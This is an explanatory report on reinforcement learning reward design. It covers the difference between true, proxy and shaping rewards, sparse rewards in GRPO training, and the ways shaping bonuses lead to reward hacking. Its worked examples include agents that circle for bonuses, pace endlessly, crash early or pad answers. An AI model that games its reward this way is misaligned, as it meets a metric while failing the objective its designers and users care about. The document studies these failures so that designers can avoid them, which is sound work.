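# Reward shaping and reward hacking: making a reward measurable and learnable while keeping it true to the objective

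## What are a reward, a shaping reward and a domain objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. After each action, the system receives a number, called the reward, and it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have applied the method to game-playing programs, robots, video recommendations and driving software, and developers of language models now use it too. Designers don't have to spell out good behaviour step by step, but the whole training process depends on the reward, so if they get the reward wrong, the system becomes good at the wrong thing.

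Reward shaping means adding extra rewards so that a system learns faster. Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high reward but does badly at the task its designer had in mind. Shaping can cause hacking, but hacking also has other causes, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a car must drive itself from a house to a railway station. At any moment the car is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and what other road users are doing. The driving software rarely has access to the whole state, so it works from observations, such as camera images and a speedometer reading. It uses these to choose an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly because of everything else on the road. The software receives its reward for that step and the cycle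 repeats, perhaps ten times a second. One complete drive is called an episode.

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, points out that a thermostat has a policy too. An engineer sets the parameters of the thermostat's policy, but in reinforcement learning an algorithm sets them from experience. After each step, the reward function takes the state, the action and the next state and returns a single number.

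The algorithm does not try to make any one reward as large as possible. It tries to maximise the return, which is the total over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards after the first and second steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 600 steps later, or one minute at ten steps a second, counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰ of its full value, about a quarter of one per cent. At γ = 0.999 the same reward counts for about 55 per cent. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 can therefore determine whether arriving at the station has any weight in the car's choices in the driveway.

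How far ahead a system plans also changes how it behaves. Gilbert and colleagues describe a car with too short a planning horizon, which may learn to slam on its brakes just before a stop sign, and one with too long a horizon, which may crawl far below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles away. For a task with a clear end, such as a drive, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) takes the undiscounted total reward as the proper statement of the problem and treats discounting as an aid to the algorithm that solves it.

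The same policy earns different returns on different days because traffic differs, so its score is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average over all the drives it might produce. These scores rank every possible policy from worst to best. Roughly speaking, a learning algorithm repeatedly estimates the current policy's expected return from experience and then changes the policy to increase it. A perfect algorithm would find the policy with the highest expected return under the reward function, whatever that policy does.

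### Four things to keep apart

The domain objective is what people want the system to achieve in its field of use. For the car, it is a good trip. The objective does not have to be a formula, and in most fields nobody has written it as one.

A true reward is a reward function that ranks policies as the domain objective does, so whenever one policy serves the objective better than another, it also has the higher expected return. For the car, this would be a full account of the outcomes of the drive. Knox and colleagues list what it might have to cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from nearby cyclists to the climate. Someone must then put a number on each item and combine them into one total, which means deciding how many minutes of delay are acceptable to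 avoid a given risk of a scrape. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and people who live beside the road will not agree on the answer. The right weights may also differ between regions, and even for one car in different contexts. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether such a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects, or how closely.

The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* says that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or a loss in a game, or profit in finance. That is reasonable for chess, but the true reward for driving is an idealisation, useful for thinking about what a practical reward leaves out.

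A proxy reward is a measurable reward function that stands in for the true one. Gilbert and colleagues observe that driving has no perfect definition but that everyone agrees it is bad to hit things, so a designer can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. A simple count of collisions is one such proxy. It captures part of what matters in driving but omits most of it. It gives the same weight to denting a bumper and killing a pedestrian, and it doesn't measure whether passengers arrive late or carsick.

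A shaping reward is an extra reward that is meant to speed up learning and does not measure an outcome anyone wants. One example is a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane, a kind of reward that Knox and colleagues found in published work on driving. The bonus is usually a sensible guide to how to drive, but a passenger who has reached their destination has no reason to care how closely the car kept to the centre. In the textbook form, the system trains on the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward, but in practice a proxy usually replaces the true reward.

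The lane bonus and a fuel penalty can both pull the car away from something more important. A fuel penalty could discourage a car from accelerating out of the path of a truck, for instance. Knox and colleagues still distinguish the two, because when two terms both measure real outcomes and have the right weights, giving up some of one for more of the other can make the trip better overall. With the right weights, the fuel penalty would hardly affect how often the car collides, because a collision is so much worse than using more fuel. But an optimiser can raise a shaping term, such as the lane bonus, while the trip as a whole gets worse. They cite a car in a racing video game whose developers reported that it missed the best racing line, partly because its reward held it near the centre of the track. Their argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on correct weights, and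 nobody yet has a rigorous method of checking those.

The boundary between a shaping reward and a domain objective isn't always sharp. Knox and colleagues class a penalty for overlapping the oncoming lane as shaping, but their list of outcomes includes obeying the law, so the penalty might well belong to the domain objective. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 used shaping and thought two more arguably did.

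The word "shaping" comes from animal training. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), the psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped behaviour by hand in 1943. *The World's First Look at Shaping*, also by Peterson, traces the first printed use of the term to a 1951 article in which Skinner advised rewarding a dog whenever it lifted its head above a line on the wall, and then raising the line. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the word in the 1990s, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) tied it to its present technical sense, a change to the reward function itself. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding the lower head position once the dog can manage a higher one, but a bonus in a reward function remains unless the designer phases it out.

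### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining more of the specified reward in a way that fails or harms the domain objective. Gilbert and colleagues describe it, colloquially called the King Midas problem, as behaviour that keeps to the "letter" of the environment but misses the "spirit" of the activity. In their example, a designer sets a system's reward at each step to minus its squared distance from the goal, expecting it to find a way through a maze. The system learns to travel around the maze instead.

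The car can do something similar. Suppose it receives 100 for reaching the station and 0.1 for every step it spends in the lane centre, at ten steps a second and without discounting. A ten-minute drive earns up to 600 in lane bonuses, and a twenty-minute drive earns up to 1,200. With the 100 for arriving, the slower drive can score 1,300 against 700 for the faster one, even though it makes the passenger miss the train.

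A high return is part of the definition of reward hacking. A car that clips the kerb because it has had too little training is not hacking its reward, since its return is low and more training should help. When the reward is at fault, more training may just make the car better at the wrong behaviour. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing both how the car drove and what return it earned. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers that used shaping and found that most did not compare their trained policies by return, which makes it hard to say whether the frequent collisions in such work come from weak learning or from the reward.

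Knox and colleagues also object to the term "reward hacking", because it implies that the system is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed function. The objection is reasonable, but the term remains in use. This report formally defines when two reward functions permit hacking where it discusses whether a proxy can be safe to optimise.

### Three demands on a reward

A system trained with a reward improves through feedback on its own behaviour. Gilbert and colleagues write that the designer must make this feedback possible, by choosing something measurable, and effective, by making the signal easy to learn from, "without compromising the integrity of the domain". In the following sections, a reward is measurable if someone can compute it from available data, learnable if the system can improve by following it, and faithful if raising it serves the domain objective.

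Integrity is somewhat broader than faithfulness because it includes how an optimised system changes the activity around it. Gilbert and colleagues compare designing a dishwasher with teaching a child to wash dishes. The dishwasher is built to satisfy a proxy for a clean dish, and people may use the sink, towels and counter differently once it is in the kitchen, whereas the child learns the activity as it already exists. A reward designer may be doing either and should know which. The comparison illustrates a concern more than it provides a test, but the concern is real for a fleet of cars on public roads, since other drivers will adapt to whatever the cars have learned to do.

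The demands conflict, as the drive to the station shows. A reward given only when the car arrives without an accident is easy to measure and reasonably faithful, but it is also sparse, meaning that it comes rarely, often only at the end of a task. An untrained car that steers more or less at random will hardly ever reach the station, so it receives zero on attempt after attempt and gets no information about which turn of the wheel was a mistake. Gilbert and colleagues compare this to a course in which the only graded assignment is the final exam.

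If the designer adds the lane-centre bonus, the reward becomes dense, meaning that it comes at most steps, and the car soon learns to follow a road. But the reward is also less faithful to the objective, because the car loses reward for moving over when a cyclist wobbles, as a good driver would.

A passenger's comfort is part of a good trip, but no sensor measures it directly. The designer could ask for a rating after each drive, but the car would then get only one number per trip and no feedback along the way. An accelerometer gives a reading at every step, which makes the reward both measurable and easier to learn from. However, running a red light smoothly would then score higher than stopping firmly in front of it. The collision count has a similar weakness, because a car can avoid all collisions by never leaving the driveway.

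The lane bonus and the collision count are different faults, though both can lead to reward hacking. The collision count is a measurement error because the designer set out to record outcomes and recorded too few of them. Deleting every shaping term from the reward function would not fix it. The lane bonus is a shaping error. Even if the rest of the reward function measures the trip perfectly, the hint may outweigh the outcomes it was meant to promote. Deleting the bonus fixes the error but slows learning. Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that, under stated conditions, lets the designer keep a hint without changing which policy is best. It doesn't fix a measurement error, because it preserves the best policy of the original reward. If that reward only counted collisions, the best policy may still be to stay parked.

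A single reward function can easily contain both faults, added together in one sum, though each has its own section below. None of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely stated which reward terms measured outcomes and which were there to help the car learn. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document this kind of choice in what they call a Reward Report.

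## Why is the objective itself seldom used as the reward?

A reward has to be measurable and learnable, and the objective itself often lacks one or both of these properties. A designer who wants a car to drive well may therefore be unable to reward good driving directly.

### Measuring the objective

A language model's developer rarely sees what a reader wanted from an answer or what they did with it afterwards, so the developer usually can't tell whether the answer was useful. Designers therefore reward something they can record. Gilbert and colleagues observe that the obvious measure for video recommendation is how long a user watches. They also presume that people use Twitter to share and read things that matter to them, not to stay on the site for as long as possible. Time on the site can be measured immediately for every user, but finding out whether the site benefited them would take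 surveys, months of waiting and some agreement about what counts as a benefit.

Human judges can fill part of the gap, but only where they can see what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write reward functions, includes ratings by two of its authors, who watched clips of simulated robots and judged whether each robot had completed its task. On simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own score. The correlation fell to 0.36 for robots that assist a patient and to 0.26 for humanoid robots. A video doesn't show how hard a robot arm presses on a patient's skin. The study had only two raters, and faults in the benchmark scores may partly explain the low correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that a person watching a video can measure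 the objective.

Some objectives are easy to check. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a switch can register that a robot has closed a drawer. In such cases the measurement problem is mostly solved, but the reward may still be too sparse to learn from.

### Waiting for the first success

Suppose the drive to the station passes 20 junctions, the car can turn left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns gets it there. The car receives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. If it turns at random, the chance that a drive succeeds is

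(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

At ten minutes a drive, the car needs on average about 20 years of continuous driving to reach the station once. Ten more junctions would multiply that time by 1,024. Every failed drive earns the same reward, so a drive with 19 correct turns earns no more than a drive with none.

Now suppose the car also receives a small reward for each correct turn, and each drive ends at the first mistake. A wrong turn reveals that the other direction was right, so the car learns the correct turn at one junction from every failed drive. It guesses wrong at about half of the junctions, so it arrives on its eleventh drive on average, and never needs more than 21. Dense rewards strongly appeal to designers because they make learning this fast.

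A better search strategy can give some of the benefit of an extra reward, depending on what the car can observe. If the car could tell that a wrong turn had sent it back to the start, a program that kept a record of its attempts would learn the route just as quickly. If it learns nothing until the end of the drive, a record can only prevent repeats, which halves the average wait to about 524,000 drives. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out more generally that purely random exploration can take exponentially long, and that even the best general-purpose strategies must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once.

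Language models start from a better position, since they have already learned from a large body of text and don't answer at random. They can still run into the same problem. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question, scores each one, and compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

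Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero. The formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, explains. The model has then generated eight full answers without getting any training signal from the reward.

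If the model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, the chance that all eight answers fail is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923,

or about 92 per cent. Larger groups help slowly. With 16 answers the figure is 85 per cent, and it takes 69 answers to bring it just below half. The same arithmetic applies to a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, since a group of eight correct answers contains no contrast either, but that model has little left to learn from the question.

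The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, sampling answers in groups of 16. Nearly 45 per cent of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35 per cent contained none at the end. If every question had been equally hard, a success rate of only about 5 per cent would have produced the first figure. More probably, the questions varied widely in difficulty, and the model kept failing on the same hard ones, from which it had the most to learn.

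Feng and colleagues' remedy keeps the test of correctness but penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. Wrong answers in the same group then earn different rewards, so the group contributes to training. In experiments with two models, this beat ordinary GRPO, with the gains concentrated on the harder problems. The penalty steers the model away from the wrong answers it is most confident in, but it doesn't show which wrong answer was closest to being right. It also depends on the model's state during training, not just on the answer, which is odd if a reward is supposed to describe the task.

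### The best reward for a limited learner

A reward that depends on the learner is less odd if the designer treats it as a training tool. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a formal way to do so, which researchers now call the optimal reward problem:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here R is any reward function from a set of candidates and A is the learning procedure. A(R) is everything that happens when A learns with R in some environment, including its early mistakes. F is the designer's score for that whole history. E averages over chance and over the environments in which the system has to work, and argmax picks the candidate with the highest average. The learner tries to maximise R, while the designer chooses R to maximise the average of F. If the objective is itself a candidate, the best reward scores at least as well by definition, so the question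 is when another candidate scores higher.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. F counted the time steps on which the animal was not hungry. Water added nothing to F, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and many of them beat every reward that depended on hunger alone. All of these treated being hungry and thirsty as worse than being only hungry. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. The size of the thirst penalty mattered a great deal, because some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the animal drank often and ate too little.

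Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an indirect reward can work better than the objective itself because it compensates for the learner's limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, doesn't remember where it has looked, and plans as if its current observation were the whole state of the world.

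The objective reward was 1 for each worm. The alternative added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same situation. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The best weights found in a search were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus. Sorg and colleagues then ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged over 200 trials.

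| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, rewarded for worms only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited, with the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Able to keep track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

When the bird was rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted, it did far worse than if it had moved at random. A likely reason is that its model recorded that a worm had once appeared at the end of one corridor, so the bird kept going back there, although the next worm was always somewhere else. The bonus for neglected actions made the bird patrol all three corridors, and it then ate about 65 per cent as many worms as a bird that could keep track of its search.

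Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues tested the explanation directly. The bird could now see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. They found the best reward for each planning depth. With no planning, the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths, the alternative reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. With eight or more steps, enough to reach a worm from any square, no alternative could improve on the objective.

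These are tiny worlds where the score is easy to count, and the researchers could try thousands of rewards, which is rarely possible when one training run takes days. The experiments show that a reward can match the objective exactly and still be the wrong one to train on. This matters for larger systems too, because every practical learner has limits of some kind.

### How much data a good hint can save

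The experiments leave open how much faster a learner becomes with a good hint. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for one algorithm. The designer supplies a guess, Ṽ(s), at the total reward that the best policy would still collect from each state s. The guess can be wrong, but the true value V*(s) must not exceed it by more than a known factor β:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm uses the guess to decide how much to explore rarely visited states and to cap its estimates of their value. If even the most optimistic estimate for an action falls below what the algorithm can get elsewhere, it soon stops choosing that action, and so stops visiting any state it could reach only that way.

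Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the total shortfall from the best policy's reward over T episodes. Leaving aside logarithms, the leading term of their bound grows with

√(number of states the hint cannot rule out × number of actions × T).

Without the hint, the term contains the total number of states. Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per episode, so the number of episodes needed to bring that average below a fixed level is proportional to the number of states the hint leaves. In the paper's example, a learner starts in the middle of a maze and the hint rules out the half without the goal, so the bound on the episodes needed falls by about half. Better hints can save far more. On the drive to the station, a reliable hint about ten of the 20 junctions would cut the possible routes from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

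How much a hint speeds up learning depends on the environment as well as the hint. In simulations, the gain was large in a double corridor, where the hint ruled out one direction, and much smaller in a single corridor, where the learner had only one way to go. Very poor hints slowed learning. Gupta and colleagues also made their hints by distorting the true values, which a designer with a new problem doesn't have.

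The algorithm uses the hint to direct exploration rather than simply adding it to the reward. The hint's influence fades as experience accumulates, so the learner still ends up pursuing the original reward. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that most practical work uses hand-made rewards that may bias the result. Their theorem is good evidence that prior knowledge can reduce the data a learner needs, but it doesn't justify a permanent bonus for staying in the lane centre.

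### Reward outcomes, not ways of reaching them

The standard textbooks advise against such bonuses. Knox and colleagues quote Russell and Norvig's textbook, which recommends measuring what one wants achieved in the environment rather than how one thinks the system should behave. Sutton and Barto give the same advice in *Reinforcement Learning*. According to Knox and colleagues, Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about good methods into the system's initial policy or its initial estimates of value. The reasoning is that a method is worth following only while it serves the goal, and a car may need to leave the lane centre to avoid a wobbling cyclist.

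The rewards that won in the animal and bird experiments break this rule. They reward drinking and trying neglected actions, which help the agent get food but don't matter to the designer in themselves. The disagreement is partly about what a reward function is for. In the textbooks, it defines the task, so anything in it that isn't an outcome is a mistake in the definition. In the optimal reward problem, F defines the task and R is a setting of the learner, like its planning depth, so the only test of R is how well the learner scores on F.

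The practical disagreement remains, and it depends on whether the learner's limit is temporary. A car that has never reached the station lacks experience. A good starting policy or a hint that fades can get it through the early stage. The outcome reward is then enough, so the textbook advice seems right here. The bird's limit is permanent, because no amount of experience gives it a memory. It recalculates its plans from its own faulty model, so better starting estimates would soon be overwritten, and its reward has to keep changing what it does for as long as it runs.

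The designer could also fix the learner's limitation instead of changing the reward. The bird that could keep track of its search did better than the limited bird did with any reward Sorg and colleagues found for it, so an odd-looking reward may be a sign that the learner needs a memory. But memory and computation cost money. In a separate test on a swinging two-part arm, changing the reward also often helped more than refining the learner's internal representation.

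A reward that compensates for a learner's limitation is specific to that learner. Sorg and colleagues moved their best rewards between two environments and lost very little, but they kept the same kind of learner throughout. Their results give no evidence that a reward tuned for a weak learner stays good when the learner gets more memory or a longer planning horizon. The reward may well limit the stronger learner's performance. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the system can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning.

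They recommend defining the true reward and any shaping reward separately and reporting the return under both. In the notation of the optimal reward problem, the designer writes down both F, the true reward, and R, the reward used for training. The outcomes-only rule then applies to F, and R can contain whatever helps the learner, provided that the return under F is used to decide what stays. If the return under R rises while the return under F falls, the team can see that the shaping reward has started to compete with the task. When the learner changes, the team can repeat the comparison and include training on F alone as a candidate.

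Separating F from R also makes F easier to write. Nobody trains on F directly, so it can be sparse, slow or expensive. A car company could score a few hundred complete drives by interviewing passengers and inspecting the vehicle, though this would be useless as a reward needed ten times a second. But F still has to be measurable, which is harder than the worm count example suggests. For driving, F would have to define a good trip, and nobody has yet written that definition. If a team uses collisions and journey times instead, it will choose the R that does best on those measures, and anything they omit will be missing from both F and R.

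## How does a shaping reward lead to reward hacking?

When a designer adds a bonus to a sound reward, the policy with the highest total reward may not be the one that serves the objective best. This can happen in several ways, most of which have the same cause. A step towards a goal is useful because of what it leads to, but the agent gets the bonus as soon as it takes the step, whether or not anything follows.

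### Collecting a bonus in a cycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recount that the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal, not for reaching it, and learned to circle the goal without arriving. The bicycle gets closer to the goal on part of every lap, so if riding away is not penalized, every lap adds reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different version, in which the agent earned a bonus for balancing and risked a fall by turning towards the goal. In both versions, the agent can earn more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

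A much smaller example shows when this happens. Five cells stand in a row, and the last is the goal. Reaching it pays 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. An agent two cells short of the goal can walk straight there, for a return of

0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 1) = 1.47.

It can also pace back and forth for ever between its cell and the next one, collecting the bonus on every other step:

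0.3 + 0.9² × 0.3 + 0.9⁴ × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58.

Pacing therefore earns more than walking to the goal. Without the bonus, pacing would earn nothing and walking to the goal would earn 0.9. The best policy under the new reward is to walk to the cell beside the goal and then turn back, so the agent behaves as intended until the last step.

| Bonus per step towards the goal | Return from going to the goal | Return from pacing for ever |
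|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

Pacing earns a higher return than going to the goal for any bonus above about 0.268. A designer who tries 0.2 sees the agent reach the goal, and may then raise the bonus to speed up learning, with no sign that the threshold is close. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.021, so a bonus of 0.1, which was harmless at 0.9, makes the agent pace endlessly.

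Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a similar grid without discounting. A bonus of any size fails there because the agent can always add another lap. Knox also considers a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This stops the pacing, but the return now counts departures from the route the designer thought was right. If someone moves the goal, or if the designer was wrong about which steps lead to it, the reward will guide the agent to the wrong place. The next section gives a more general fix.

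Some designers block the cycle with a rule. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moved between street-level panoramas and earned early rewards once it came within 200 metres of its goal. These rose from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counted as having arrived. To stop the agent from collecting them repeatedly, the researchers gave each panorama's reward only once, and only if the agent was getting closer to the goal. The rule removes the endless loop, but a longer path could still earn slightly more than a shorter one. The early rewards would also total 4.5 times the reward for arriving if the agent passed a panorama every 10 metres on a straight approach.

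### Repeating a subgoal instead of finishing

The Brown slides also cover a robot soccer case that Ng and colleagues reported in 1999. The robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game. Touching the ball is usually necessary for scoring, but the robot earned this reward whether or not it scored.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

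DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that the agent received on the way to finishing. According to OpenAI's account, however, the team trained the agent on the game's existing score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Under the definitions used here, the score was therefore a proxy and the mistake was a measurement error, although the game's makers may well have meant the targets as a guide round the course. Removing the targets would not have fixed the reward, because the score came from them.

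Marklund and colleagues use a model with three states to explain why the agent doesn't collect the subgoal reward and then finish as well. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, until it gets a chance to move on. It then passes through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, to the goal, where it receives a large reward and returns to the common state. Suppose the reward at the goal is 20 and the chance of moving on from the common state is 1 per cent at each step. An agent that moves on whenever it can receives an average reward of about 0.19 per step.

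Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for being in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that always moves on would average about 0.21 per step, because it still spends nearly all its time waiting. An agent that stays in the intermediate state would get 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this model.

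Their proof covers only the three-state model, but they identify two features that should make other tasks vulnerable: a rewarding outcome that is hard to reach again, and an intermediate state that is easy to revisit and whose true reward is much lower than average. Many real tasks have the first feature, since a finished task usually stays finished. The example also suggests that a bonus that is small relative to the goal reward can do more than small harm, because the agent can collect it about a hundred times in the time it takes to get back to the goal.

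### Meeting the letter of a subgoal

An agent may also satisfy the test for a subgoal in a way that doesn't help with the next stage. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only stacked bricks, so they rewarded the parts of the task: 0.125 when the fingers were around the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

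They ran into several failures while designing this reward. In one, the terms for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. If that point was on the underside, for instance, turning the brick over would raise the point without lifting the brick. This shaping term was supposed to detect a grasp but measured the height of a point, so it contained a measurement error of its own.

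The arm also sometimes held the brick and never stacked it, because it had to give up the grasping reward before it could discover the stacking reward. This failure is a little different because stacking was the better policy even under the shaped reward, unless the weights were very different when the failure occurred. In the published version of the reward, holding the brick in exactly the right position earned at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over an episode of 150 steps, while arms that stacked reliably earned more than 100.

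The way a designer combines reward terms can also create a loophole. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, starts with a reward that adds a robot's forward speed to its alignment with a commanded direction. The robot can earn reward from either term alone, so it is still rewarded for driving fast in the wrong direction. The tutorial then multiplies the terms to require both. But when both terms are negative, their product is positive, so a robot that faces directly away from the commanded direction and drives in reverse gets the same reward as one that faces the commanded direction and drives forward, as the designer intended.

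### Prolonging or ending a run

Many runs end when the agent succeeds or fails, so the agent has some control over how long it keeps collecting reward. If a designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step, the undiscounted return changes by c times the number of steps. Knox explains that this leaves the best policies unchanged when all runs have the same length. When lengths differ, a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs, even though adding the same amount to every step seems neutral.

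Marklund and colleagues discuss an experiment, published by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, in which an agent had an incentive to prolong its run. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ended the game and all further reward. The reward function, which the experimenters had trained from data instead of writing by hand, gave reward for reaching the top rung of the ladder. The agent stayed on that rung, where it could remain indefinitely. Rewarding a language model for longer answers creates a similar incentive to pad them.

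A penalty at every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode early, even by failing. Suppose the designer of the car that drives to the station wants it to hurry, and so subtracts 0.1 from its reward at each step, with ten steps a second. Arriving adds 100 and crashing subtracts 100. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps, so a successful trip returns 100 − 600 = −500. Crashing into the gatepost straight away returns about −100, so an agent that maximises this reward will crash as soon as it can.

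The same kind of penalty is harmless in Knox's grid, where the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal. The run can end only at the goal, so the agent gets the highest return by reaching it as soon as possible. If a task can end in other ways, the designer has to compare the total penalty for the remaining steps with the penalty for the worst ending. One driving reward that Knox lists subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision and adds 1 for success, so without discounting, an immediate crash gives a higher return only if the drive would take more than 1,100 steps.

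### Faster learning and a lower ceiling

A shaping reward can also produce a system that does the task, but less well than it could have. This is harder to notice than an agent that circles forever.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that earns a bonus for staying near the lane centre. Combined with rewards for safety, this bonus can lead the car to follow slower vehicles indefinitely. Overtaking requires leaving the lane centre and accepting some extra risk, so the car loses reward on both terms before it gains any time. The survey still describes shaping as useful in practice and predicts that designers will keep using it until a better way of learning appears. This is reasonable, because a car that stays behind slower vehicles is more useful than one that never learns to steer.

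The loss in final performance is easy to miss because shaping helps at first. Early in training, a system without the bonus may never have succeeded, so almost any shaped reward looks better. If the team stops training then, by choice or because the budget runs out, it never sees whether the unshaped system would have overtaken the shaped one. When the shaped system stops improving, the team may blame the difficulty of the task, since it rarely knows how well the best possible policy would perform.

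Early progress can be misleading, as it was with Popov and colleagues' arm. When rewarded for both grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. An extra reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it then made no further progress. Anyone comparing the two rewards by time to first grasp would have called the addition a success. The arm learned to stack only with a further set of rewards, which rose as the held brick approached the other one.

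Plotting only the shaped return can also hide the problem. In the row of five cells, an agent that stops walking to the goal and starts pacing raises its shaped return from 1.47 to 1.58, while its return under the original reward drops from 0.9 to zero. The graph would show steady learning, so it helps to report both returns. The city navigation researchers avoided this problem by reporting only the rewards for reaching the destination, even for agents trained with early rewards.

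A designer can sometimes speed up learning without adding a shaping bonus. Popov and colleagues also started some training runs partway through the task, at points reached by an arm that could already do it. With a reward for stacking alone, every arm they trained this way learned to stack within a million steps, compared with somewhat under ten million for shaped rewards from the ordinary starting position. This method changes where the arm practises without changing the definition of success, but it needs a demonstrator or a trained controller to supply the starting points, which a new task may not have.

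### What a stronger optimiser finds

A flawed reward does damage only if the agent discovers how to exploit it. Take the five cells again, with the bonus at 0.3, and give the agent a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Beside the goal, a planner that looks two steps ahead compares 1.3 for finishing now with 0.27 for stepping back and forward again. It finishes. A planner that looks three steps ahead can consider a detour followed by finishing:

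0 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9² × 1.3 = 1.323.

This is more than 1.3, so the agent steps back, intending to finish two steps later. When it returns to the cell beside the goal, it repeats the calculation and steps back again. The better planner never reaches the goal, even though the reward function is the same and the planner has made no error about the next three steps.

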